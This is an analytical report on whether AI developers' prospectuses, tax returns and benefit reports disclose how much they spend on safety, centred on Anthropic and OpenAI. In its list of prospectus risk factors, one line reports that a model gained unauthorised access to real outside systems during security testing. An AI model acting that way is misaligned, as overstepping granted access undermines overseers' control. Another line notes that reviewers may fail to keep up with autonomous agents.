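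Costs might be easier to separate at Anthropic than at some other companies. Daniela Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic is "unusual" because it runs its business teams and its research teams separately, so Anthropic can presumably separate research costs from sales costs in its internal accounts. Dividing research costs between making models more capable and making them safe is harder, because many researchers probably do both.

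### Critics and the company's defence

Section 366 lets Anthropic define its own success, and most of the published criticism is about that freedom. The criticism applies to the report even where the critics were discussing something else. Experts whom Ortutay interviewed about the prospectus thought the company had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, worried that people inside Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" might not ask the right questions about measurement.

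Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, put the objection more bluntly in June. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she told Fortune, arguing that the public should define the altruistic mandate of AI companies. Anthropic wrote its own mandate in the five pillars. The company would answer that somebody had to write one, that it published the result, and that it invites scrutiny from people who own no shares. Amodei also told Fortune that Anthropic wants to be open when its researchers find AI doing harm. Publishing unwelcome findings makes a company more believable, but it doesn't change the budget.

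Lévesque goes further and concludes that AI companies of every legal form eventually resolve tensions in favour of financial interest. Her main explanation is that training and running models costs so much that each company has to keep investors happy. A consistent series of safety spending figures would be a fairly good test of this. Her case would look stronger if safety's share of Anthropic's costs fell in the years after the listing. Identifying such a trend will take more than one annual report, and Anthropic will have to keep its definitions the same.

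Gadinis was more hopeful. He expected the listing to produce much more information, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. That seems right about revenue and legal risk, but investors may be less curious about safety research unless they think too little of it could ruin the company.

Anthropic defends its record by citing the commercial cost of its choices as much as their outcomes. In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed actions he thought were inconsistent with the company's mission, including $500 billion of computing deals and heavy use of its own computing to speed up AI research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called those ordinary business and replied with a list of safety choices that had been "very costly to us commercially". Mowshowitz, who reproduced the exchange, agreed that the choices had cost Anthropic a substantial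 amount but thought other considerations had forced several of them.

Many of the costs on Amodei's list would never appear in a figure for safety spending. Anthropic gave up revenue by delaying its Mythos model and by refusing to sell to companies based in China. Accountants don't record lost sales as an expense, so a developer that gave up $1 billion of business for safety would have the same accounts as one that never had the customers. Anthropic could, however, count the cost of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, because they take staff and computing.

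## What stock-market prospectuses add

Anthropic decided what to put in its Public Benefit Report, but securities law sets most of the contents of its prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It filed the public version on 26 October and a first amendment on 2 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

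### Audits, lawsuits and regular reports

A PBC can meet its reporting duty to stockholders without publishing any accounts, but a company that sells shares to the public must publish annual financial statements with an independent auditor's opinion on them. Outsiders can then read the audited figures, whereas OpenAI's tax returns showed only whether an audit had taken place.

The Anthropic figures that drew the most attention cover the first nine months of 2026 and come from unaudited interim statements (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The latest full year that an auditor could have examined is 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion. It took in more than that in the first quarter of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Audited figures for 2026 should appear in Anthropic's first annual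 report as a listed company, due by the end of March 2027.

The SEC's staff review a prospectus and can ask for changes, but the agency doesn't vouch for the numbers. Anthropic told investors on the cover of its prospectus that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus misstated something important or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake, but its directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. A buyer with only ten shares can sue on these grounds, while a suit over a PBC's balancing duty requires a much larger holding.

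The threat of a lawsuit makes any safety figure in a prospectus more believable. If a developer wrote that it had spent $2 billion on safety in 2025 and the real amount was $500 million, people who bought its shares would have a fairly good case against it. They would have almost no case if the developer had written only that it was deeply committed to safety, because courts generally treat statements like that as too vague for investors to rely on. The same threat gives the company's lawyers a good reason to advise against including a figure, particularly when nobody agrees on what counts as safety.

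Once listed, a company must meet reporting requirements that PBC status alone does not impose. It must publish an annual report with audited financial statements and quarterly reports with unaudited ones, and it must promptly disclose major events. Its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the annual and quarterly reports.

### What Anthropic spent

Anthropic's operating expenses for the first half of 2026 were about $17 billion. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists the amounts for the three largest categories. Subtracting these from the total gives the amount for everything else.

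| January to June 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | 8.95 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.17 |
| Personnel | 3.15 |
| Everything else | 1.71 |
| Total operating expenses | 16.98 |

These categories mostly describe types of cost, like the rows in Part IX of a nonprofit's tax return, and neither safety nor research is among them. A safety researcher's pay presumably falls under personnel and their experiments under computing, along with the computing used to answer customers' requests.

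Anthropic probably didn't give a separate amount for safety elsewhere in the filing either. Zvi Mowshowitz read it closely for what Anthropic told investors about danger, and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". A published safety budget would have been obvious evidence against that conclusion, so he would have had good reason to discuss it.

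The staff figures don't narrow the estimate of safety spending much. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If one in ten of them worked on safety, which is an invented figure, a proportional share of the first-half personnel bill would be $315 million. Adding a tenth of the computing bill would bring the total to $1.2 billion, which is almost certainly too high because customers use so much of the computing.

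The estimate could also be far too high because it may include stock-based compensation, meaning pay in shares. Anthropic's stock-based compensation was $2.2 billion in the half-year, up from $286 million a year earlier. If all of that is in the personnel category, the cash cost of the same safety staff would be only about $95 million. The cost of a share award depends on what the shares are worth when the company grants it, so Anthropic's safety spending could double on paper just because investors valued the company more highly.

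Computing has a similar pricing problem, and the November amendment shows how large it can be. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year and up from $433 million in all of 2023. About $5.0 billion of computing in that quarter came from short-term deals, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The reported cost of the same safety experiment would therefore depend on which contract the company charged it to.

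Franzen reported that some of Anthropic's contracts also require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use. If a safety team ran its experiments on chips that would otherwise have sat idle overnight, the extra cost to Anthropic would be close to nothing. An accountant could defensibly use that figure or assign the team its share of the whole contract, which might come to millions of dollars.

Anthropic did disclose a separate amount for charity. Its third-quarter results include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Rijo quoted the company as saying that those charges and the short-term computing were the main reasons for the quarter's operating loss of $567 million, which followed an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Some of the matched donations may go to groups that work on AI safety, but the total doesn't show how much.

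The need to explain a large change is probably the best guide to when a cost gets its own number in a prospectus. Anthropic had to explain a swing of $1.5 billion, whereas a safety budget that grew steadily along with everything else would need no explanation.

### Nearly $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic has promised far more money for computing than it has spent. Its October filing left the total of these commitments blank, so readers had to work it out from the individual deals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one figure in its headline, while *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the filing, puts the total at about $800 billion. The two totals presumably cover different agreements.

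A week later, Anthropic supplied the missing figure, reporting about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September. Nearly all of it was for computing and infrastructure. The commitment to Google's cloud business had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion that week. A single equipment lease accounts for about $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

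These contracts fix how much computing capacity Anthropic buys, but Anthropic decides how to use it. Over the life of the contracts, it could move 1 percent of the $895.4 billion, or about $9 billion worth of computing, into or out of safety research without changing any of the amounts it reported.

The episode does show an advantage of prospectuses. Anthropic had to complete the figure before the shares could go on sale, and it did so within a week. No comparable process would make a PBC fill a gap in its benefit statement.

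### Safety as a selling point and a risk

Anthropic used its commitment to safety to help explain the company to investors. On the prospectus cover, it described its PBC form as consistent with that commitment, and it later wrote that careful development could bring an "age of miracles". It also warned of "existential risks to society". Mowshowitz thought it mentioned these risks only briefly and treated keeping AI under control mostly as a routine problem. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

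The risk factors, a list of things that could hurt the business, fill about 94 of the prospectus's 335 pages. Several concern safety:

- Many employees joined because of the safety mission, and Anthropic warned that they might leave if they felt it wasn't living up to its values.
- During security testing, its model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems.
- People who review the work of autonomous AI systems may be unable to keep up with them.
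- Some agreements with outside evaluators, who test its models, expose Anthropic to unlimited liability for certain claims by third parties.
- "No single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, a warning that Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, picked out.

The warning about employees makes safety spending harder to define. If researchers stay at Anthropic because it takes safety seriously, part of the safety budget also pays for recruitment and morale, and a sceptical investor might prefer to count that part as a staffing expense.

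Anthropic's liability to evaluators shows how a safety measure can be costly without appearing in the accounts. Under US accounting rules, a company generally records a possible loss only when the loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. Until a claim meets both conditions, Anthropic's promise to cover it may add nothing to reported expenses, even though an evaluator might have refused to do the testing without that promise.

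Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, Nolan reported. That would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion of first-half revenue. Investors need to know this because the company could lose that revenue by enforcing its rules. The estimate measures how much business got past the safeguards, but it doesn't show what the safeguards cost. A developer with a tiny enforcement team might report a lower percentage because it had caught fewer violators.

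In the November amendment, Anthropic added a warning about its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for matching safeguards to what its models can do. It said it might "imminently" reach the point the policy defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This would bring extra safety requirements, which would presumably cost money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors it was prepared to embed outside evaluators in the company but would not slow its development unless the rest of the industry did too.

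### The duty to balance

On the prospectus cover, Anthropic also warns investors about its directors' balancing duty, which an ordinary company would have no reason to do. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had listed the duty in June among the matters investors should follow.

Listing has made the duty easier to enforce, because the minimum holding needed to sue is now $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83.

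Anthropic's prospectus would not help investors much in working out how much the company spends on safety. An investor would want that figure whether their complaint was that Anthropic spends too much, at stockholders' expense, or too little to honour its stated purpose.

### Research as a single expense

Accounting rules are the main reason the figure for safety spending is missing. US companies generally record research and development as an expense in the year they do it, because nobody can be sure it will ever produce anything of value. They must disclose the total for each year, but they don't have to divide it by purpose.

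The rules define research as a search for new knowledge, and development as turning that knowledge into a new or improved product. Work to make a model more capable and work to make it less dangerous can both meet the definition. If a developer spent $4 billion training a model and $1 billion studying whether the model would deceive its users, it could report $5 billion of research and development without separating the two amounts.

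Even if a company reported how much of its research budget went to safety, the figure would leave out some of its safety spending. Accounting rules exclude routine testing of products already in commercial production from research and development. Tests of an unreleased model would normally count, but everyday monitoring of a released one probably wouldn't. The figure would also leave out the pay of staff who ban customers for trying to build weapons and of lawyers who deal with regulators. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from Anthropic on subjects that included product safety. The cost of answering is arguably a safety cost, but it wouldn't count as research.

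For financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, new rules require listed US companies to show in the notes to their accounts how much of each main expense went on items such as employee pay and depreciation. Anthropic should start doing this in its annual report for 2027. Readers will see more clearly what kinds of things the company buys, but pay for safety researchers and for engineers who speed up Claude will still be included in the same amount.

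One existing rule could, in principle, require a listed company to disclose its safety spending. Listed companies must disclose significant expenses that they regularly report to the executive who allocates their money, if those expenses are included in the profit figure that the executive uses. If Dario Amodei received such a total for safety every month, Anthropic might have to publish it. A company that tracked computing and payroll by type, but never added up the safety portion for its chief executive, would not have to disclose a safety figure under this rule.

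### SpaceX, MiniMax and Z.ai

Three AI developers that are not PBCs have also gone public. SpaceX, which took over xAI in early 2026, listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of language models, listed in Hong Kong in January. Their prospectuses were subject to much the same rule on research spending as Anthropic's.

| Developer | PBC when it listed? | Market | Total for research and development required? | Separate safety amount required? |
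|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | United States | Yes | No |
| SpaceX, including the former xAI | No | United States | Yes | No |
| MiniMax | No | Hong Kong | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | No | Hong Kong | Yes | No |

The international accounting standards that most companies use for a Hong Kong listing differ from the US rules on when a company may treat development costs as an asset. They also require companies to report their total research and development expense, but not what the research was for.

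PBC status therefore did not change which safety figures these companies had to disclose, but it did require Anthropic to explain to investors a duty that the other three don't have.

SpaceX's accounts are also harder to interpret because the company launches rockets and sells satellite internet access, businesses in which "safety" has an older and more familiar meaning. A single safety total for SpaceX could consist mainly of work on launches. Investors do get some information about AI as a separate business. An October post by Parekh (2026) attributed SpaceX's first profit as a public company to it. But investors can't learn about the AI business's safety research from its profit, just as they can't learn about safety research on Claude from Anthropic's profit.

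Investors in SpaceX now get audited accounts that xAI never had to publish as a Nevada benefit corporation. Those accounts are a much better source on the business's costs, but the yearly report Nevada required might have been a better source on safety work.

MiniMax and Z.ai have a continuing duty similar in some ways to the duty to publish a benefit statement. The Hong Kong exchange expects every listed company to publish a yearly report on environmental and social matters. It asks for the percentage of products recalled for safety and health reasons, and for the money or time given to community projects. A company can omit such items if it explains why. The recall measure is a poor fit for a language model, and neither item covers spending on AI safety. But the report is public and uses named measures, which is more than Delaware requires of a PBC.

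### OpenAI's unpublished prospectus

OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. In June, Axios thought OpenAI would probably publish one before Anthropic priced its shares. By July, OpenAI's listing had reportedly slipped to 2027, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026), and in late October Parekh also expected it in 2027.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has already submitted a confidential draft. In June Parekh called a filing a rumour, but in an October post about Anthropic he counted OpenAI among three companies that had filed. A company can keep a draft confidential while the SEC reviews it, and doesn't have to make it public until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The public might therefore see nothing until a few weeks before the sale.

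When OpenAI Group PBC's prospectus appears, it should be the first public filing since the nonprofit's 2018 tax return to show the whole laboratory's costs. But the rules will let OpenAI report all of its research spending as one amount.

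## How reliable such filings are in general

Even if an AI developer published a total for safety spending, readers would still have to decide how far to trust it. Too few AI developers file these documents for anyone to calculate an error rate, so the best evidence of how reliable the filings are comes from those of other charities and benefit corporations.

### Fundraising costs on Form 990

Accounting researchers have studied fundraising costs extensively because charities have an incentive to understate them. Donors want their money to go to the cause, and rating agencies score charities on the program ratio, the share of total expenses that goes to programs. A charity can improve its ratio by reporting a fundraiser's salary as a program expense, even if the fundraiser's work stays the same.

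Many charities report no fundraising costs. Among nonprofits that raised at least $50,000 in contributions, 37 percent reported none, according to research by the Urban Institute and a philanthropy center at Indiana University that the finance magazine CFO described. Bigger charities were less likely to report zero, but nearly a fifth of those that took in more than $5 million did. RBC Ministries, a religious nonprofit in Grand Rapids, raised more than $29 million in 2004 and reported no fundraising costs.

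In *Expense Misreporting in Nonprofit Organizations* (2006), Ranjani Krishnan, Michelle Yetman and Robert Yetman investigated charities that reported zero fundraising costs on their tax returns. They searched the charities' websites for signs of fundraising and compared a sample of the returns with audited financial statements. Michelle Yetman told Poets&Quants, a website about business schools, that the audited statements often included fundraising costs, but that misreporting is hard to prove.

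The zeros were more common where donations or managers' pay depended more heavily on the program ratio, which suggests that some were deliberate. In newer research, Eric Chan and Xinyu Zhang linked inflated program ratios to how much a charity's managers earn, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* (2020).

Other zeros have innocent explanations. Some charities don't know the accounting rules. Others correctly report zero because an affiliate raises money for them and Form 990 leaves out the affiliate's costs. OpenAI's nonprofit was in a similar position in 2024, when related organisations paid the chair of its safety committee. A very low figure can be correct for the charity but mislead readers about the group it belongs to.

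The research gives strong reason for caution about any future safety total. A developer that wanted to look responsible would have the same incentive to inflate its safety spending as a charity has to inflate its program spending. It could also do so more easily, because many AI researchers could be counted as either safety or non-safety staff, while someone who writes appeal letters is plainly a fundraiser.

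The warning matters much less for OpenAI's recent returns. In 2024, grants made up 97.9 percent of the nonprofit's expenses. Even if OpenAI had misclassified all its remaining expenses, the true program ratio would have been between 97.9 and 100 percent, and OpenAI reported 98.7 percent. The nonprofit also received hardly any contributions that year, so it had little reason to impress donors. The 2018 return is more vulnerable to misclassification, because OpenAI used a single percentage to split most of its staff and office costs.

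### What audits and tax examinations catch

If a charity's audited statements include costs that it left off its return, the audit has probably helped. In *The Effects of Governance on the Financial Reporting Quality of Nonprofit Organizations*, Yetman and Yetman (2004) found that stronger oversight is associated with better reporting. The link was more consistent for what they called market-based governance, presumably pressure from funders. OpenAI's nonprofit has had little of that pressure lately.

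Auditors also miss reporting errors. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* describes a charity that reported zero fundraising costs in both its audited statements and its return, even though it had a part-time employee who only raised money, an executive director who helped, and some direct-mail appeals. At another charity, a tax specialist from the audit firm prepared a return with zero fundraising costs. These are two of nine case studies, too few to estimate how often this happens. But if an auditor can overlook a paid fundraiser, one could easily miss that a safety researcher spends a third of the week making a product faster.

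The comparison that exposed the zeros was possible because both documents have a place for fundraising costs. Neither returns nor audited statements normally have one for safety costs, so an outsider can't check one against the other for safety spending. Audited statements are also harder to get. When *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* was published, nearly 2.4 million returns were online, but only a minority of state charity offices required charities to release their audited statements.

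The IRS is even less likely to catch an error. It examines fewer than 1 percent of exempt organisations' returns in a typical year. If it picked returns at random, which it doesn't, the chance that it examined any of the nine OpenAI filed for 2016 to 2024 would be less than 9 percent. An examiner would concentrate on whether the organisation deserved its exemption or owed tax. Moving $5 million from capability research to safety research on the return would affect neither, provided both served the charity's purpose.

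### Missing benefit reports

The first problem with benefit corporations is that the report may not exist. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, looked for the reports of 123 companies that had formed as benefit corporations by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia, which all required a public yearly report.

State records showed that 23 of the companies had closed, merged or become inactive, which left 100. Of these, 76 had websites, and Murray searched every page of them. He tried to contact the other 24, but only two replied, and both admitted that they had never produced a report. Murray finished the search for contacts in less than a week so that word wouldn't spread and prompt companies to write reports in a hurry.

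Eight of the 100 companies had a report. Excluding the 22 that never replied, the rate was still only about 10 percent, below the 30 to 60 percent Murray had expected. One company explained that it was still "in pilot mode without revenue", apparently unaware that the law made no exception for companies at that stage.

The 8 percent figure shouldn't be applied to Anthropic or OpenAI, because the companies Murray studied were young and many were probably tiny, whereas both AI developers can easily afford lawyers. Whether a company reports may depend more on its size than on its legal duty. According to *Benefit Corporations* (Wilburn and Wilburn, 2019), more than half of S&P 500 companies publish social responsibility reports, and most of those companies are not benefit corporations. Anthropic's voluntary Public Benefit Report fits that pattern.

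Weak enforcement is more relevant to AI developers. Most states with benefit corporation laws didn't require companies to file their benefit reports with a government office, so no official could have found a missing report by checking the filings. Nevada, where xAI was later a benefit corporation, was one of these states. Customers also had no right to sue over a missing report, even when a company admitted that it had none.

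Murray also criticized what the laws required companies to write. Most states followed a model law that requires a description of the good a company has done and an assessment against a third party's standard, but exempts both from outside audit or certification. Companies could therefore comply without giving any amounts. B Lab, the nonprofit that had promoted these laws, thought Delaware's looser reporting rules were too weak.

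Nobody could properly repeat Murray's survey in Delaware. The Grunin Center confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations in 13 jurisdictions with usable public records, but it found no public list for Delaware, which it expects is one of the main hubs. A Delaware company may also send its statement only to stockholders, so a missing statement on its website doesn't show that it broke the law. Even public lists can mislead, since only about 1,000 of the 3,057 names on Colorado's list were in good standing in April 2026.

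Some listed PBCs publish numbers. Warby Parker, an eyewear company that listed in New York in 2021, reports how many pairs of glasses it has helped distribute to people who need them. This suggests that a PBC will report a number when its benefit is easy to count and the total makes the company look good. But glasses are much easier to count than safety research, and a few well-known companies don't show the compliance rate for all listed PBCs.

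### Checking a grant against the recipient's return

An outsider can check a grant because it should appear on two organisations' returns. The donor lists it on Schedule I. The recipient reports its total contributions and lists large gifts separately on Schedule B. A public charity may black out the donors' names on Schedule B, but the amounts generally stay public, so a reader can look for a gift of the right size.

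OpenAI's 2024 grant of $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety is a good one to check against the Center's own filing because the amount is distinctive. The Center had revenue of $10.2 million that year, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a page on a website that helps charities find funders. A charity with broad public support generally has to list only gifts above 2 percent of its contributions. For the Center that is at most about $204,000, so OpenAI's grant should have its own line. An anonymous gift of exactly $333,333 would nearly prove that the Center received the money.

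The grant could be real even if no such line appears. OpenAI also listed $333,333 for the Center in 2023, and that is a third of $1 million, so these look like instalments of a $1 million grant. If the Center counted the whole promise as revenue when OpenAI made it, one of its returns would show about $1 million and the next would show nothing. OpenAI's own accounts and tax return had a similar mismatch in 2018.

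Grant databases can make this check seem to have succeeded when it hasn't. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists the $333,333 among grants that the Center received in 2024, with the purpose "Research to ensure AI Safety". But the site names the funder and repeats OpenAI's wording, so the entry almost certainly comes from OpenAI's return and is not independent confirmation.

With the names blacked out, OpenAI's $1 million gift to Meridian Prime for the AI Safety Fund is harder to match by amount, because it looks the same as two other gifts to Meridian Prime. Cause IQ, another database, lists grants of exactly $1 million from Founders Pledge and from a fund of Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

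The purpose of the grant is easier to confirm. The Schmidts' fund also labelled its grant for the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers to study the risks of advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit that promotes AI safety, helped set up the Fund and lists OpenAI as one of the Fund's supporters. An early version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page names Meridian Prime as the Fund's administrator. Two donors and the Forum therefore agree on where such money was supposed to go, but none of this confirms that OpenAI paid $1 million.

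Identifying the recipient also takes some care. Kindora, a grant-finding website, lists Meridian Prime in Brooklyn, while Cause IQ lists it in Dillon, Colorado. Kindora also cites a Form 990-PF for 2025 as its source, though OpenAI reported the grant on a Form 990 for 2024. The taxpayer number on Schedule I is a more reliable way to identify the recipient than either address.

Meridian Prime was also only an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the Fund as a $12 million pool from four developers and four philanthropic supporters. The Fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. Some of OpenAI's 2024 money may not have reached a researcher until then, or may still be undistributed. Adding OpenAI's $1 million to the Fund's awards would probably count part of it twice.

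Matching grants to recipients' returns can make OpenAI's 2024 grant total more believable, but it doesn't work for most of what developers spend. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supported the same Fund, but as ordinary taxpayers they don't publish a Schedule I. When a laboratory spends money on its own researchers, no recipient files a return that an outsider could check.

### The Frontier Model Forum's return

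The Forum's tax return shows some of what developers pay for joint safety work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023. It's exempt under section 501(c)(6), which covers business associations, so it files a public Form 990.

The Forum's first return, which Siviq reproduces, covers July 2023 to June 2024. The Forum took in $2,000,000 in membership dues and spent about half of it.

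| Expense, July 2023 to June 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $401,888 |
| Legal fees | $202,278 |
| Advertising | $165,105 |
| Travel | $73,882 |
| Everything else | $183,267 |
| Total | $1,026,420 |

The dues are consistent with four founding members paying $500,000 each. All the company directors on the return came from those four firms, and the Forum was owed exactly $500,000 at the end of the year. The return doesn't break down the dues by member, so this is an inference. If it's right, OpenAI's dues for that year exceeded the $333,333 it gave the Center for AI Safety in 2024, and they don't appear in its nonprofit's list of grants.

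Since the Frontier Model Forum exists to promote AI safety, a broad count would treat all $1,026,420 of the spending on its return as safety spending. A narrower count would leave out overheads, but the return doesn't list them separately, because only charities and social welfare groups have to divide their expenses between programs, management and fundraising. According to the Forum's annual report, programs took 55 percent of spending in one of its first two years and 61 percent in the other. Applying those percentages to the return's total puts program spending between about $565,000 and $626,000.

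The Forum reported that no accountant had audited, reviewed or compiled its financial statements, so nobody outside it had verified these numbers. It also used the program section of the form rather loosely. Of the three activities it described there, one was programs, such as working groups and papers on best practice. The others were "development", which meant recruiting members, and "admin", which included hiring staff and setting up an office. Counting everything in that section as safety work would therefore overstate the Forum's safety spending.

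The Forum's return lists no grants because Meridian was running the AI Safety Fund at the time. The Forum took over the fund after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The November 2025 awards alone exceeded the Forum's $3 million of operating revenue for its 2025 financial year. If the Forum paid them itself, they should appear on its return for the year to June 2026, which is due by May 2027 with an extension. The Forum's reported spending could then rise several times over, partly because money that developers and philanthropists had already given moved from one organisation to another.

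### A nonprofit that still runs its own laboratory

The Allen Institute for AI is more like OpenAI before 2019. It's a nonprofit that trains its own language models and employs its own researchers, so their pay belongs on its tax return.

Even so, the Institute's return would list safety work separately only if the Institute chose to report safety as its own program, and it would be difficult to decide which work to include. In 2024 its researchers worked with the University of Washington on WildGuard, a tool that detects harmful requests and checks whether a model refuses them. The Institute then used data from WildGuard to train its own Tülu 3 models. It could reasonably count the cost as safety research or as part of building a model, and work done by people on the university's payroll wouldn't appear on the Institute's return.

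## Whether these filings could carry verified safety figures

Anthropic has already published a figure of the kind that its filings lack. In September 2026, it estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that safety research had taken about 6 percent of the computing it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. No law required Anthropic to publish that web page. A developer that can calculate such a figure could presumably include one in a tax return or benefit statement.

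### The 6 percent estimate

Anthropic released the estimate alongside measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Days earlier, its chief executive had called on developers to coordinate on "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. An agreement to slow down would require a way to see what each developer uses its chips for. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

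The definition excludes work that advances both safety and capability, as well as the separate computing that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. For these reasons the company called the share conservative. When it counted only the research and development done with AI, the safety share was about 12 percent. Anthropic's safety researchers may therefore rely more on AI agents, and less on huge training runs, than their colleagues do, which would fit the company's remark that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model.

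The estimate omits salaries because it measures computing rather than money. Converting it to dollars gives only a loose upper limit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone to research and development, and the July share had held for three months, safety research would have used about $600 million of computing. The real amount is probably much lower because customers use a lot of the capacity.

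The estimate has a stated entity and period, a partly defined category, and a public page, but no outside check. Anthropic plans to add one by embedding evaluators from several independent organisations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as this one. "Monitor" could mean looking at a chart every month or tracing a sample of computing jobs back to their code, but only the second would test the estimate. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will go ahead with the evaluators even if other developers don't slow down.

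Some evidence suggests that outside evaluators are willing to criticize Anthropic publicly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Its objections included the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic had relied on. An evaluator willing to publish such criticism might also report it if Anthropic overstated the share of its spending that goes to safety.

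### An invented developer with $10 billion of research computing

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer uses $20 billion of computing in a year, half of it for research and development. Projects that serve only safety take $600 million of the research half. Mixed projects, such as training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, take another $1.4 billion. Classifiers that screen customers' requests take $500 million of the computing that serves customers.

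| Definition of safety | Amount | Share of research computing | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only projects | $0.6 billion | 6% | 3% |
| The same, plus half of the mixed projects | $1.3 billion | 13% | 6.5% |
| The same, plus all of the mixed projects | $2.0 billion | 20% | 10% |
| All of these, plus the classifiers | $2.5 billion | Not comparable | 12.5% |

The broadest estimate of safety spending is about four times the narrowest, and the developer could defend either. It could also choose which total to divide by, so it might report safety's share as 20 percent or 3 percent in a press release without stating a false number.

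The measured safety share also depends on which week is chosen. Suppose the developer spends $150 million on research computing in each of 40 ordinary weeks and $400 million in each of 10 weeks when it trains a large model, with two idle weeks for maintenance. Its safety-only projects account for $12 million of that in every working week, which is 8 percent in an ordinary week and 3 percent in a training week. Applying one week's share to the year's $10 billion would give $800 million or $300 million, while the true total is $600 million.

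Anthropic's July week may have been typical, but one week isn't enough to tell. Its spending on computing was also growing fast, so the July share is a poor basis for estimating December's.

### Four places for a figure

The OpenAI Foundation could report AI model safety as a separate program in Part III of its tax return without anyone's permission. The return is public and would show the entity and year, and readers could check the grants with the recipients. But the amount would leave out nearly all of OpenAI's safety work, because the company does that work, not the foundation.

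The Foundation could use the text beside the amounts in its return to state what OpenAI Group PBC had spent on safety. OpenAI used this text in the 2023 return to give a total for financial support that must have come mostly from the company. But no accountant would have checked the safety figure, and it might not appear until more than ten months after the year ended.

A PBC's board could get spending figures reported more directly, because under the Delaware Code the company would have to report on any spending measure the board adopted as a standard. Anthropic's board could adopt the measure the company already uses, extend it from one week to a full year, and state the exclusions in the definition.

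The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects or helps to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), so trustees who wanted a verified safety figure would have a good chance of getting one. However, Mowshowitz pointed out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. At OpenAI Group PBC, the Foundation appoints the directors and could pick people who favour providing such a figure.

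A board measure alone would not require a company to publish its safety share or have an outsider check it. The board could also drop the measure before the next statement, which might come up to two years later, so the company might report the figure once and never again.

A clause in the charter or bylaws would last longer. Delaware law lets such a clause require an annual public statement and the use of an outside standard, but neither would produce a spending figure unless the standard included one. The law also joins "use a third-party standard" and "attain a periodic third-party certification" with "and/or", so a company could adopt a standard without having its compliance certified.

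In Delaware, a charter amendment generally needs a proposal from the board and a majority vote of the stockholders, but stockholders can change the bylaws without the board. At Anthropic, the founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, so the founders could pass a bylaw of this kind or block one that other stockholders wanted. At OpenAI Group PBC, the Foundation could not pass one alone with its 26 percent, but it could with the support of Microsoft's 27 percent if every common share carries one vote.

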